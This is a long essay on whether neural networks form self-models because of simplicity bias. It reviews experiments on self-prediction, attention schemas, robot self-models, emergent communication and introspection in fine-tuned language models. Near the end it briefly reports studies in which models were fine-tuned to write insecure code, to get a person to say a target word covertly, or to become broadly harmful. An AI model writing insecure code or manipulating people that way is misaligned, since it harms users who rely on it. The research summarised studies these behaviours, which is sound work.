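Even where a self-model would be shorter, the simplicity bias of random weights may not favour it. The prior over functions assigns a probability to each input-output function, whereas a self-model is part of how a network computes its function. Two networks can give the same output for every input even if only one contains a self-model. The function has the same Kolmogorov complexity whichever network computes it, and both networks have the same test error, so evidence that networks generalise well cannot distinguish between them.

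A bias over functions could explain grokking without a preference for compact internal programs. Researchers analysed a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it had learned, without being given the method, to place numbers on a circle and add them by adding angles. Before it learned this method, it got most of the unseen sums wrong, so it was computing a different function. The penalty on large weights also contributed to the change.

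The argument depends on a bias that can distinguish two networks with identical outputs. The learning coefficient λ can do this because it describes a region of weight space, and networks in different regions can compute the same function. Consider a network with ten inputs, two hidden tanh units and two outputs, without bias terms. Both outputs should equal the tanh of the same weighted sum of the inputs. This shared quantity represents a fact that two tasks have in common. The network can compute it once and send it to both outputs, or compute it separately for each output.

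| Arrangement | Conditions on the 20 incoming weights | Conditions on the 4 outgoing weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit serves both outputs, the other is unused | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Each unit serves one output | 20 | 2 | 11 |

In the shared arrangement, the unused unit's outgoing weights must be zero, but its ten incoming weights can take any values. In the separate arrangement, all the incoming weights must be right, but for each output only the sum of the two outgoing weights matters. λ is half the number of these conditions. If we ignore constant terms, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples favours the shared arrangement by odds of 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, to one.

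As in the calculation with bits, this preference for sharing holds only if the shared quantity is complex enough to compute. With one input instead of ten, λ is 2.5 for the shared arrangement and 2 for the separate one, because switching off the spare unit still fixes two weights, while duplicating the quantity fixes only one more.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop this idea for Turing machines, which are idealised mathematical models of computers. A universal machine runs each program by reading its code from a tape, and they allow it to misread entries with some probability. These noisy codes form a continuous space, much like a network's weights. For each entry *i* and input *x*, they count the ways errors at that entry alone make the output wrong, and call this count *g*ᵢ(*x*). The average of *g*ᵢ(*x*)*g*ⱼ(*x*) over the inputs determines, to second order,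 the shape of the loss around a correct program. The loss rises quadratically in every direction if the entries all affect the output in independent ways, but overlapping effects leave some directions flat to second order.

Two programs that give the same outputs can therefore have different neighbourhoods in parameter space, and a Bayesian learner can favour one of them, though not necessarily the shorter one. Murfet and Troiani show that a program that corrects its own errors has many vanishing low-order terms, which limits how large λ can be. Error correction generally requires redundancy, but a shared self-model would remove redundancy. Their results concern Bayesian inference over noisy Turing machines, so they do not establish that gradient descent has the same bias.

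Direct comparisons of networks give some reason to doubt this argument. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that generate the same image, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by SGD. The SGD networks had what they call fractured entangled representations, in which regularities lack a single representation and features that should be independent are mixed together. The evolved networks largely avoided this. A robot with a fractured representation of itself might encode the length of its arm once for reaching and again for avoiding obstacles.

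*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that most current learning methods are likely to produce fractured representations, because unified ones are rare among the representations that solve a given problem. If so, separate rules may take up more of weight space than a shared rule in realistic networks, unlike in the ten-input example. However, generating a single image is a narrow test, and trained networks do reuse some components. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the same edge detectors help recognise wheels, faces and buildings. Experiments would have to test separately whether networks also reuse facts about themselves.

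### Tasks that do not depend on the system

If no correct answer in the training data depends on the system's own state, *n* is zero in the formula above, so the simplicity argument predicts that no self-model will form. This applies to ordinary image classification, where the right label for a photograph of a dog is the same whichever network classifies it.

It also applies to most of a language model's pre-training. The next word in a novel depends on what its author wrote, not on the activations of the network that predicts it. The loss rewards accurate probabilities, so a network benefits from being less confident when its guesses are poor. But it can produce suitable probabilities directly, without separately representing its own reliability.

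Other tasks depend on the system performing them. In an experiment cited in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), rhesus monkeys declined to answer when their memory was uncertain. A robot's next observation depends on how it moves, and a language model that can use a calculator does better if it can tell which sums it would get wrong. The argument is therefore stronger for agents, and for language models trained on the results of their own actions, than for models that only predict text written by others.

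### Imitation as the shorter solution

A language model can talk about itself without a self-model. Its training text is full of statements such as "I'm not sure" and "I remember it well", and to predict them it must learn how people describe themselves. It can then produce similar statements about itself with almost no increase in its description length, whereas a representation of its own states would add to that length. Suppose such a representation takes 600 bits and saves 0.2 bits on each example whose correct answer depends on the model's state. The savings offset the 600 bits only after 3,000 such examples, and ordinary text contains few, if any.

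Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain how imitation can weaken evidence. They define a mimic as something that has a visible feature because of how an observer reacts to its resemblance to something else. Viceroy butterflies look like toxic monarchs because predators avoid monarchs. The wing pattern is good evidence of toxicity in a monarch but not in a viceroy, although a viceroy might happen to be toxic too.

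Pre-training selects a language model's outputs for resembling human text, which people read as meaningful. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we cannot infer consciousness from outputs that would indicate it in a person. They leave open whether language models are conscious, but hold that establishing it would take further evidence. The same reasoning applies to self-models. When a person says "I'm not sure", they are normally uncertain, but a language model may produce the words because people write them in similar contexts.

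Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument leaves room for self-models. They accept that current models are no longer pure mimics, because post-training can also reward correct answers and successful actions, and that a model might imitate people successfully by acquiring human-like internal states. If observers are demanding enough, imitation could require real abilities. For example, the obvious way for a model to behave reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one, and they suggest that the same pressure could produce self-representation. In that case, a self-model might be the simplest way to imitate people well.

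Dev had already answered the general charge of "mere mimicry" with a stronger claim, that complete imitation of human behaviour requires the structure that produces the behaviour, because that structure is the most compact explanation of it. But a language model can have a low loss without imitating people completely. Dev also doesn't distinguish a model of people from a model of the network itself. If asked how it added two numbers, a network with a perfect model of people would output that it carried the one, whatever calculation its layers had performed.

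### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers can test these accounts by changing the system or its training and comparing the effects on several behaviours. The table gives the expected result if a network relies entirely on a shared self-model, on separate rules, or on imitation of human text.

| Experiment | Shared self-model | Separate rules | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the internal representation behind one behaviour that depends on a fact about the system | Other behaviours that depend on the same fact also change | Only that behaviour changes | Self-descriptions may change, but other behaviour does not |
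| Change one of the system's abilities, then retrain it on one affected task | It also adjusts on the other affected tasks | Each task needs its own retraining | Self-descriptions stay close to what people would say |
| Ask about traits in which the system differs from people | Answers fit the system | Answers fit only in situations that training covered | Answers fit people |
| Remove human self-description from the training data | The self-model remains if other tasks depend on the system | The rules remain | Human-like self-descriptions largely disappear |

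A real network may combine these solutions, so the results could be mixed. The question about unusual traits also needs care with language models, which could answer correctly by repeating what their training text says about other AI systems.

Dev proposes training large models on machine logs, formal mathematics or shuffled text, and predicts that signs of human-like experience would mostly vanish. The imitation account predicts the same result, so this test cannot distinguish the two explanations. Dev also predicts that these signs would weaken without weight decay and similar restraints. To test this for self-models, researchers would have to compare networks that perform equally well on the main task, since a network that has learned less of everything would also have a poorer self-model.

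One way to test Hammond's version is to compare the same language model before and after reinforcement learning. Fluent self-description before that stage would be consistent with imitation, while a self-model that appeared only afterwards would support his view that simplicity is not sufficient for one.

The most direct test of the simplicity argument is to train otherwise similar networks on different numbers of tasks that depend on the same fact about the system. If the argument is right, networks trained on few such tasks should use separate rules, and a shared representation should appear once there are enough tasks to make it simpler than the separate rules combined.

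## Networks trained to predict their own activations

Researchers have tested the link between self-models and simplicity in the opposite direction, by training networks to predict their own activations and then measuring whether the networks became simpler. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave ordinary classifiers this second task. For each input, a network had to output a classification and also a prediction of the values that some of its own hidden units took on that input. The loss adds the two tasks together:

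loss = *w*_c *L*_c + (*w*_s/*n*) Σ (*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

*L*_c is the cross-entropy loss for classification, *a*ᵢ is the activation of hidden unit *i*, *â*ᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and *n* is the number of activations the network predicts. The second term is the self-modelling objective, and *w*_s sets its weight relative to classification. For example, an MNIST network with 512 hidden units has 522 outputs, ten for the digits and 512 for the predictions.

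| Task | Network | Layers predicted | Self-modelling weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer of 2,000 units | The extra layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDb film reviews | Word embeddings and one hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100, 500 |

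The researchers trained every variant ten times, including baseline networks without the self-modelling objective. They then removed the prediction outputs, so the networks they compared differed only in their weights.

They measured complexity in two ways. The first is the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer, since a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero and have little effect. The second is the learning coefficient, which estimates the effective number of weights near the trained solution.

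### Lower complexity at similar accuracy

| Task | Spread of final-layer weights | Learning coefficient | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Narrower, usually more so at higher self-modelling weights | Lower, and falling as the self-modelling weight rises | Almost unchanged in most networks |
| CIFAR-10 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and falling as the self-modelling weight rises | No improvement |
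| IMDb | Narrower, more so at the higher weight | Lower, more so at the higher weight | Slightly better, especially at the higher weight |

The exceptions on MNIST were the networks with 64 and 128 hidden units at self-modelling weights of 20 and 50. Their average accuracy was low and their learning coefficients were anomalous. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that the self-modelling task overwhelmed the classification task, and that training therefore never reached a minimum around which they could measure the coefficient. The loss also divides the self-modelling weight among the predicted activations, so each activation counts eight times as much in a network with 64 hidden units as in one with 512.

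Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network trained to predict its own activations also learns to make itself predictable, and that this acts as regularisation. They had not expected classification to improve, and it did so only on the film reviews.

### Why self-prediction can simplify a network

When a network is trained to predict its own activations, gradient descent can lower the loss either by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. The second is possible because activations change with the network's weights, unlike the fixed targets of ordinary training, such as a photograph's label.

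A case with one hidden unit, which is not in the paper, shows both effects. Let *a* be the unit's activation and *v* the weight that multiplies it to give the prediction. The prediction is *va*, and the self-modelling loss is

(*va* − *a*)² = (*v* − 1)²*a*²

The derivative of this loss is 2(*v* − 1)*a*² with respect to *v*, and 2(*v* − 1)²*a* with respect to *a*. If *v* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, the derivatives are −4 and 1. For simplicity, suppose that gradient descent can change *a* directly. A step of size 0.1 then raises *v* to 0.9 and lowers *a* to 1.9. The prediction has improved, but the activation keeps shrinking as long as *v* differs from 1.

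If the steps are very small, *a*² − (*v* − 1)² stays constant throughout training, so we can calculate where training ends. Starting from *v* = 0, an activation of 2 shrinks to 1.73 while *v* rises to 1. An activation of 0.5 shrinks to zero, and *v* stops at 0.13. The prediction error reaches zero in both cases, but in the second this is because the activation itself is zero. In a full network, shrinking a unit that classification depends on would raise the classification loss, so the units most likely to disappear are weakly active ones that contribute little to the main task.

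The shrinking depends on the network being able to move its own target. If the gradient calculation treated the target as a fixed number, the derivative with respect to *a* would be 2*v*(*v* − 1)*a*. With *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, this is −1, and the same step would raise the activation to 2.1. Training full networks with fixed targets would therefore be a good test of the mechanism, but the paper reports no such experiment.

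Some of the same researchers give the general formula in *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post that answers questions about the paper. For a whole layer, the loss is ‖(*W* − *I*)*a* + *b*‖², where *W* holds the predicting weights, *I* is the identity matrix (which copies every activation unchanged) and *b* is a set of constants. The constants allow another solution. If *W* is zero and the constant for one unit is 3, the network predicts 3 for that unit whatever the input, and the loss pushes the unit's activation towards 3. Once the activation is always 3, the unit is perfectly predictable but carries no information about the input.

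### Copying as a perfect answer

The output layer of the MNIST network takes its input from the same hidden layer it has to predict, so it can predict perfectly by copying each activation to the matching output. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows from the architecture. The same is true of the film-review network. The CIFAR-10 network can copy its extra hidden layer, but it has to reconstruct that layer's input.

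Copying does not interfere with classification, because the classification outputs have their own weights. Once a network copies perfectly, the self-modelling loss is zero whatever the activations are, so the loss no longer favours simple activations. Any simplification must occur while copying is still imperfect. Copying also requires no information about how the image produces the activations. A network that copies has a self-model only in the sense that some of its outputs match its activations.

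In the post, the researchers accept that copying would be the best possible answer to the self-modelling task, but they report that the networks did not fully adopt it. *W* moved towards the identity matrix, yet the difference between them did not approach zero. A reader asked why, since copying does not constrain the classification weights. The researchers replied that gradient descent finds local optima and has to balance the two losses.

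However, a difference between *W* and the identity matrix does not prove that the predictions are imperfect. Suppose two hidden units always have equal activations. A network that predicts each one as the average of the two makes no errors, although its weights for them are all 0.5, where the identity matrix has ones and zeros. The prediction error would show whether the predictions are imperfect, but the paper reports accuracy only for the main task, as a commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* noticed. The post adds that the effects persisted when networks predicted earlier layers, which the output layer cannot simply copy, but it gives no figures.

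### Missing comparisons and uncertain measurements

Premakumar and colleagues compared self-modelling networks only with networks that had no second task, so the result may have little to do with self-prediction. One reader of the post proposed a comparison with activation regularisation, which penalises large activations and involves no prediction. The researchers replied that their loss resembles this penalty but also depends on how the activations vary together, and said they would run the comparison. Another reader suggested that the second task used up capacity that would otherwise have gone into overfitting. To test this, researchers could train a network to predict the activations of a separate, frozen network. That task would be just as large, but the network could not make its targets simpler.

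The gradient for a classification weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so smaller activations may slow the growth of these weights under SGD, the optimiser used for MNIST and IMDb. Part of the narrower spread of weights could then reflect slower learning rather than a simpler network.

The learning coefficient is even harder to interpret. Premakumar and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by trying many combinations and looking for loss curves that rose smoothly to a plateau. They also calculated an acceptance rate, the share of the sampler's steps that an exact sampling method would accept. It should be close to 1, but theirs was relatively low. They think this is because they never reduced the step size, which made the sampler behave more like gradient descent than random exploration. If so, the reported values may not be learning coefficients, though comparisons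 within one task are safer because they used the same settings.

Another problem could produce the reported trend by itself. The estimate, *s* times the average excess loss of nearby weights, assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum. But the researchers trained the self-modelling networks on the joint loss and computed the estimate from the classification loss alone. If self-prediction held the weights slightly away from the best values for classification, some nearby weights would have a lower classification loss, which would reduce the estimate. With *s* = 1,000, a gap of 0.005 in the loss would lower the estimate by about 5 even if the network were no simpler. A higher weight on the self-modelling loss would tend to widen the gap. Premakumar and colleagues saw falling loss curves, the sign of this problem, especially in networks with excessive self-modelling weights.

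Even if the networks did become simpler, the experiment does not show that simplicity leads to self-models. The researchers required the networks to predict their own activations, and lower complexity followed. If simplicity does lead to self-models, the baseline networks should also develop them when the task calls for one, but the researchers did not look for them there.

### Later work on self-prediction

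No independent replication of the study appears to have been published by October 2026. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) cites a 2026 journal version of it but tests a different kind of self-prediction that copying cannot solve. The main test system has 24 components with built-in roles. For example, some are critical, and some form pairs that can replace each other. The learner disables or replaces components, records how the system's performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor is then tested on the effects of interventions that the learner has never carried out.

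As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error across 30 runs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In another experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that interventions no longer matched their effects, and the error was 0.0740 instead of 0.0138. The predictor had therefore learned something specific about the system, but it did not reliably identify components that work only in combination. Using it to choose actions was better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using the recorded results directly.

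In a reinforcement learning variant, an agent predicts its next internal representation from its current one. Copying the current representation does not generally give a perfect prediction, because the target is the representation at the next time step. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that adding this prediction as an extra loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The small effects on accuracy in the three classification tasks may therefore not carry over to agents.

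### Predicting attention

Premakumar and colleagues also proposed that a network that predicts itself should be easier for other networks to predict. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested this with transformers, in which attention scores determine how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. The attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. Michael Graziano, who co-wrote both papers, has developed the theory for many years.

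The researchers trained some networks to classify images and also to predict their own attention, with 95 per cent of the loss weight on classification and 5 per cent on prediction. Control networks only classified images. The researchers recorded the attention scores of these "sender" networks and scrambled half of the records. They then retrained the last part of other networks, the "receivers", to tell genuine records from scrambled ones. Each figure in the table is an average of 27 measurements, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

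| | Receiver predicts its own attention | Control receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Sender predicts its own attention | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Control sender | 54.58% | 52.78% |

On average, self-prediction in the sender raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and self-prediction in the receiver raised it by 6. Self-prediction therefore helped mainly by making a network's attention easier for other networks to read. It did not significantly improve image classification, either on the original images or after retraining on a different pair of categories.

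Sparser attention might also explain the sender's advantage. The networks with an attention schema also had a component that switched off some of their attention scores, and the control networks did not. Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step, so the records were sparser, and scrambling may be easier to spot in a sparse pattern. Their second experiment, on the new image categories, rules out a general benefit from extra complexity, but it does not separate the effect of self-prediction from that of sparser attention. Testing a network with the same switching component but no reward for predicting its attention would help separate the two.

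In a third experiment, two networks coloured an image together over many turns. Their shared reward rose with each newly coloured pixel and fell when both chose the same pixel, and neither could see the other's current choice. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had an attention schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed teams, the network without the schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner with the schema had become more predictable. The networks differed in the same two ways as before, so sparser attention could have contributed here too.

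*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a module to a transformer led to higher classification accuracy, faster learning and better performance on noisy images. The module compresses the transformer's attention scores into a limited set of codes and reconstructs the scores from them, and the loss includes the reconstruction error. But the module also adds the reconstructed scores to the originals before the transformer uses them, so the compressed signal directly changes how the network processes its input. That change could explain the gains, whether or not the network has a self-model.

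### Robots that model their own movement

A robot has a more practical use for a self-model, because predicting the result of a movement lets it practise without moving. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps robots of different complexity in *On the origins of self-modeling*. They trained a self-model for each of six simulated robots, using data from that robot's random movements. The self-model predicted the robot's next state from its current state, such as the position and speed of its joints, and a command to its motors. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then learned to control the robot using only these predictions. For comparison, the same algorithm learned from an equal amount of data without a self-model.

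At 1,000 data points, the self-model's advantage grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, roughly its number of joints. A straight line accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the advantage (R² = 0.90). On a physical robot with 12 degrees of freedom and 6,000 data points, the reported improvement was 3,000 per cent. A simulated robot also learned both walking and jumping using a self-model trained once, without new data.

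Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a simple organism with few tasks can manage with one model of everything, while a complex one benefits from a separate, reusable model of itself. This agrees with the calculation that a self-model saves more description length than it adds only if enough tasks use it. The correlation comes from only six robots, though, and they differ in more than their number of joints. The self-model also supplies as much simulated practice as the algorithm needs, so some of the advantage may come from extra practice. The researchers trained the self-model as a separate component, so their results bear on how useful one is to a robot but not on whether a network would develop one unprompted.

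## Self-models that appear without a self-modelling objective

A network can benefit from a self-model even if its training loss has no self-modelling objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for catching a ball will score higher if it keeps track of its own arm. The simplicity argument predicts a self-model only where the task depends on the system itself in this way. So when a self-model seems to appear unprompted, it matters whether the task rewarded it indirectly.

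### An agent that keeps track of its attention

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated agent to catch a ball. The ball is one black pixel that falls through a grid, first diagonally and then straight down. At every step, random noise turns other pixels black, about half of them in the main experiment. Only the agent's attention window, which is three by three pixels, is free of noise. The agent has to keep this window on the ball and move a paddle to catch the ball at the bottom.

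The agent has no memory and no direct reading of where its window is, so at each step it must infer the location from a noisy image. It also sees a second grid containing a black square the size of the window, and can move the square down one row per step, either straight or diagonally. The square starts at the window's location but has no effect on the ball, the window or the score. In an earlier version of the task by Wilterson and Graziano (2021), the square always showed the window's true location, but Piefke and colleagues let the agent decide how to move it.

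The agent gains half a point for each step on which the ball is inside the window and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss.

| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
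| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Agent trained with the square fixed to the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent relied on the square, and its own way of using it worked as well as the built-in version. To find out what the square recorded, the researchers trained a separate network to infer the window's location from the square alone. It picked the correct one of 64 locations 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the set-up, because the square starts on top of the window and both move down one row per step. The network was right 40 per cent of the time even when the square moved randomly, so the agent's learned movements added about 21 percentage points.

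The square supplied information that the image lacked, but it did not copy the window's path. A network that saw only the image located the window 60 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for one that saw both the image and the square.

Piefke and colleagues also trained one agent at each of five noise levels. Making the square move randomly hurt the agent's performance most at intermediate levels, where the window is hardest to locate from the image. When noise turns every pixel black, the window stands out as the only clear patch. Even then, the square still carried information about the window, although the agent hardly needed it. The agent may have been tracking itself without a benefit, but there could be a simpler explanation. One network chooses the movements of both the window and the square, so the two could move alike just because they depend on the same hidden units.

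The agent received no reward for putting the square in any particular place. But it could not score well without tracking its window's position, so the task indirectly rewarded self-tracking. The researchers also gave the agent a marker of the right size, in the right starting position, with the same three moves as the window. They acknowledge this help and propose to repeat the experiment with an unstructured resource. So far, they have shown that an agent can learn to use a ready-made marker to represent itself, which is easier than creating a representation from nothing.

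### Agents that learned no human language

A language model may use "I" only because people do. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* avoids this problem with pairs of small recurrent networks that never see human text. Each agent receives a private number (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, both agents must choose actions that depend on both numbers, so they need to exchange messages. A message is one of six symbols or silence, and speaking carries a small penalty. The agents share a reward for correct actions.

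The task requires the agents to remember their numbers and send them. They learned to do both, and each pair developed its own code. With messages, they acted correctly on their partner's number 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without.

An echo channel returned each agent's last message to it, but replaced the symbol with a random one a quarter of the time. In all ten training runs, agents became more likely to speak again after a corrupted echo, by an average of 12 percentage points, while their partners' behaviour did not change. From an agent's hidden units, the researchers could read the symbol it had chosen to send with perfect accuracy, but the symbol that was transmitted only 75 per cent of the time. The agent therefore keeps a record of the symbol it chose, which it can compare with the echo.

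An agent might also react to any feedback line that contains symbols. To rule this out, the researchers trained more agents with different feedback and then changed one symbol in it.

| What the feedback carries | Change in speaking after the agent's own symbol is altered | Change after the partner's symbol is altered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's last message | +23.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Nothing | 0.0 points | −0.3 points |
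| The agent's message from a different episode | 0.0 points | +0.1 points |
| Both agents' last messages, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 points | +7.0 points |

Agents learned to ignore feedback from another episode, even though it has the same statistics as a real echo. When messages were unlabelled, nothing in the input marked which symbol was an agent's own, so the agent had to learn to identify it.

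The response was also stronger when it was more useful. When the researchers forced a mismatch at step 1, 2 or 3, speaking rose by 36, 16 or 3 points respectively. The messages sent in response improved the partner's accuracy by 25, 8 and 1 points, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. By the third step, the partner already knows the number, so a correction is hardly worth sending. In a variant where an agent's number changed during the episode, its corrections gave the new number instead of repeating the old message.

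The reward has no term for self-monitoring, but the agents share it, so each agent benefits from repairing a garbled message because that helps its partner act correctly. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* argues that the agents still learned on their own what to compare the echo with, which message was theirs, and when to respond.

In both experiments, self-tracking improved the score, so training would favour it even without a preference for simple solutions. Neither team compared self-tracking agents with equally successful agents that don't track themselves, or measured which kind is simpler.

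### Preferences learned from choices alone

Language models already have the vocabulary to describe preferences, so accurate self-reports may require little new learning. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated when such reports appear. They invented preferences for 100 pairings of a character with a type of product, such as Gregor Samsa with washing machines. Each has five weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. The weights are random, so common sense is no guide to them. An option's score is

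U(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

where *p*ᵢ is the weight on attribute *i*, *x*ᵢ is the option's value for it, and the minimum and maximum are the ends of that attribute's range. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 60. If hotel A is louder than hotel B by half the range and larger by half the range, its score is lower by 50 − 30 = 20 points, so the character chooses B.

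The researchers fine-tuned language models to make these choices by answering "A" or "B". They used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The training data contained neither these questions nor the attribute weights.

They then compared three sets of weights: the intended ones, those implied by the model's choices, and those the model reported. Decision performance is the correlation between the intended weights and those implied by the choices. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights implied by the choices and those the model reported, so a report can be faithful even if the model learned the wrong preference.

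In Qwen3-32B, decision performance was already 0.82 at checkpoint 1,000, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

This depended heavily on model size. The team trained five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and all eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because both reflected common sense. Training on random preferences disrupted this agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

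The training loss never rewarded self-report, but the researchers favoured it when they chose the settings for the main run. They ranked 15 random candidates by the average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. The 32-billion-parameter model's partial recovery in the size comparison did not depend on this search.

The delay may be specific to Qwen3. Across 15 training configurations of Google's Gemma-4 models, either decision performance and faithfulness rose together or faithfulness stayed low throughout. Only runs with the 31-billion-parameter version achieved strong results on both measures.

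The reports are also about a role the model plays. It is asked how it weighted each attribute while imagining that it is, for instance, Prometheus. The preferences do govern its choices in that role, but it could answer by learning what Prometheus likes, without representing anything about itself.

### Where the model stores the preferences

To see what had changed between the two checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter's layers one after another. Decisions and reports responded five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them.

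They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and did not report faithfully when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only late layers gave faithfulness of about zero or below, so having fewer trainable weights does not explain the improvement. Putting the preferences in early layers therefore helps to cause faithful reports in this model, but nobody has explained why ordinary training put them there in the larger model.

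A faithful report could match the state it describes by chance, but a grounded report must also be caused by that state. Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence of grounding in 32 pairs of small adapters, each trained for 24 steps on a single new character. One member of each pair was built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

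The average similarity was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones. In faithful models, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In unfaithful models, contributions to reports also peaked there, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

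However, every faithful adapter in this comparison used the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the early checkpoint, so longer training could explain some of the difference. A further test avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, where similarity and faithfulness were still correlated, but only weakly (0.20). The two groups also overlap in similarity, so a report with low similarity may still be grounded.

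### Models that describe their fine-tuned behaviour

In other experiments, researchers ask a model about itself without assigning it a character. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on three tasks from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). One teaches a model to prefer risky gambles to safe rewards, and another teaches it to write insecure code. In the third, "Make Me Say", the model tries to get a person to say a target word without using it. Betley and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models could describe these behaviours without having been trained to do so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that can state, "The code I write is insecure".

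Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change to a model is enough to produce self-aware answers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one trained column and one trained row. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this means training 14,000 numbers instead of 40 million. The researchers applied such an adapter to a single layer and asked the model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. They also replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The table gives the share of answers that they classified as self-aware.

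| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from the adapter's effect | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

This comes closer to measuring simplicity than any of the other experiments. It shows that a short addition to a pre-trained model is enough to produce accurate self-description, but not that training prefers short additions, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves.

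The result also suggests how a model could describe itself without observing itself. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector for every prompt, and that vector represents something like "risk", the vector could make the model more likely both to choose risky bets and to use the word "risk" when asked about its preferences. Fine-tuning trains the model to choose the bets, and the matching self-description is a side effect.

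Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that a vector from one task produced few self-aware answers on the other (10 to 22 per cent). They suggest that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" instead of one unified self-awareness. The test does not establish this, because the two vectors carry different content and would differ even if one shared mechanism turned both into self-descriptions. A better test would be to disable the mechanism that turns the risk vector into self-descriptions and check whether the model can still describe its code.

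These self-descriptions can also change with the models' behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studies models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. The models rated themselves as more harmful after this fine-tuning, and the ratings fell again once further training had corrected their behaviour. The effects were strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code.

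### Predicting the next word

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict a single word of its own answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each answer was one of 50 randomly assigned labels. After fine-tuning, the model was better at predicting what its first or second word would be, even though the training data contained no questions asking it to do this.

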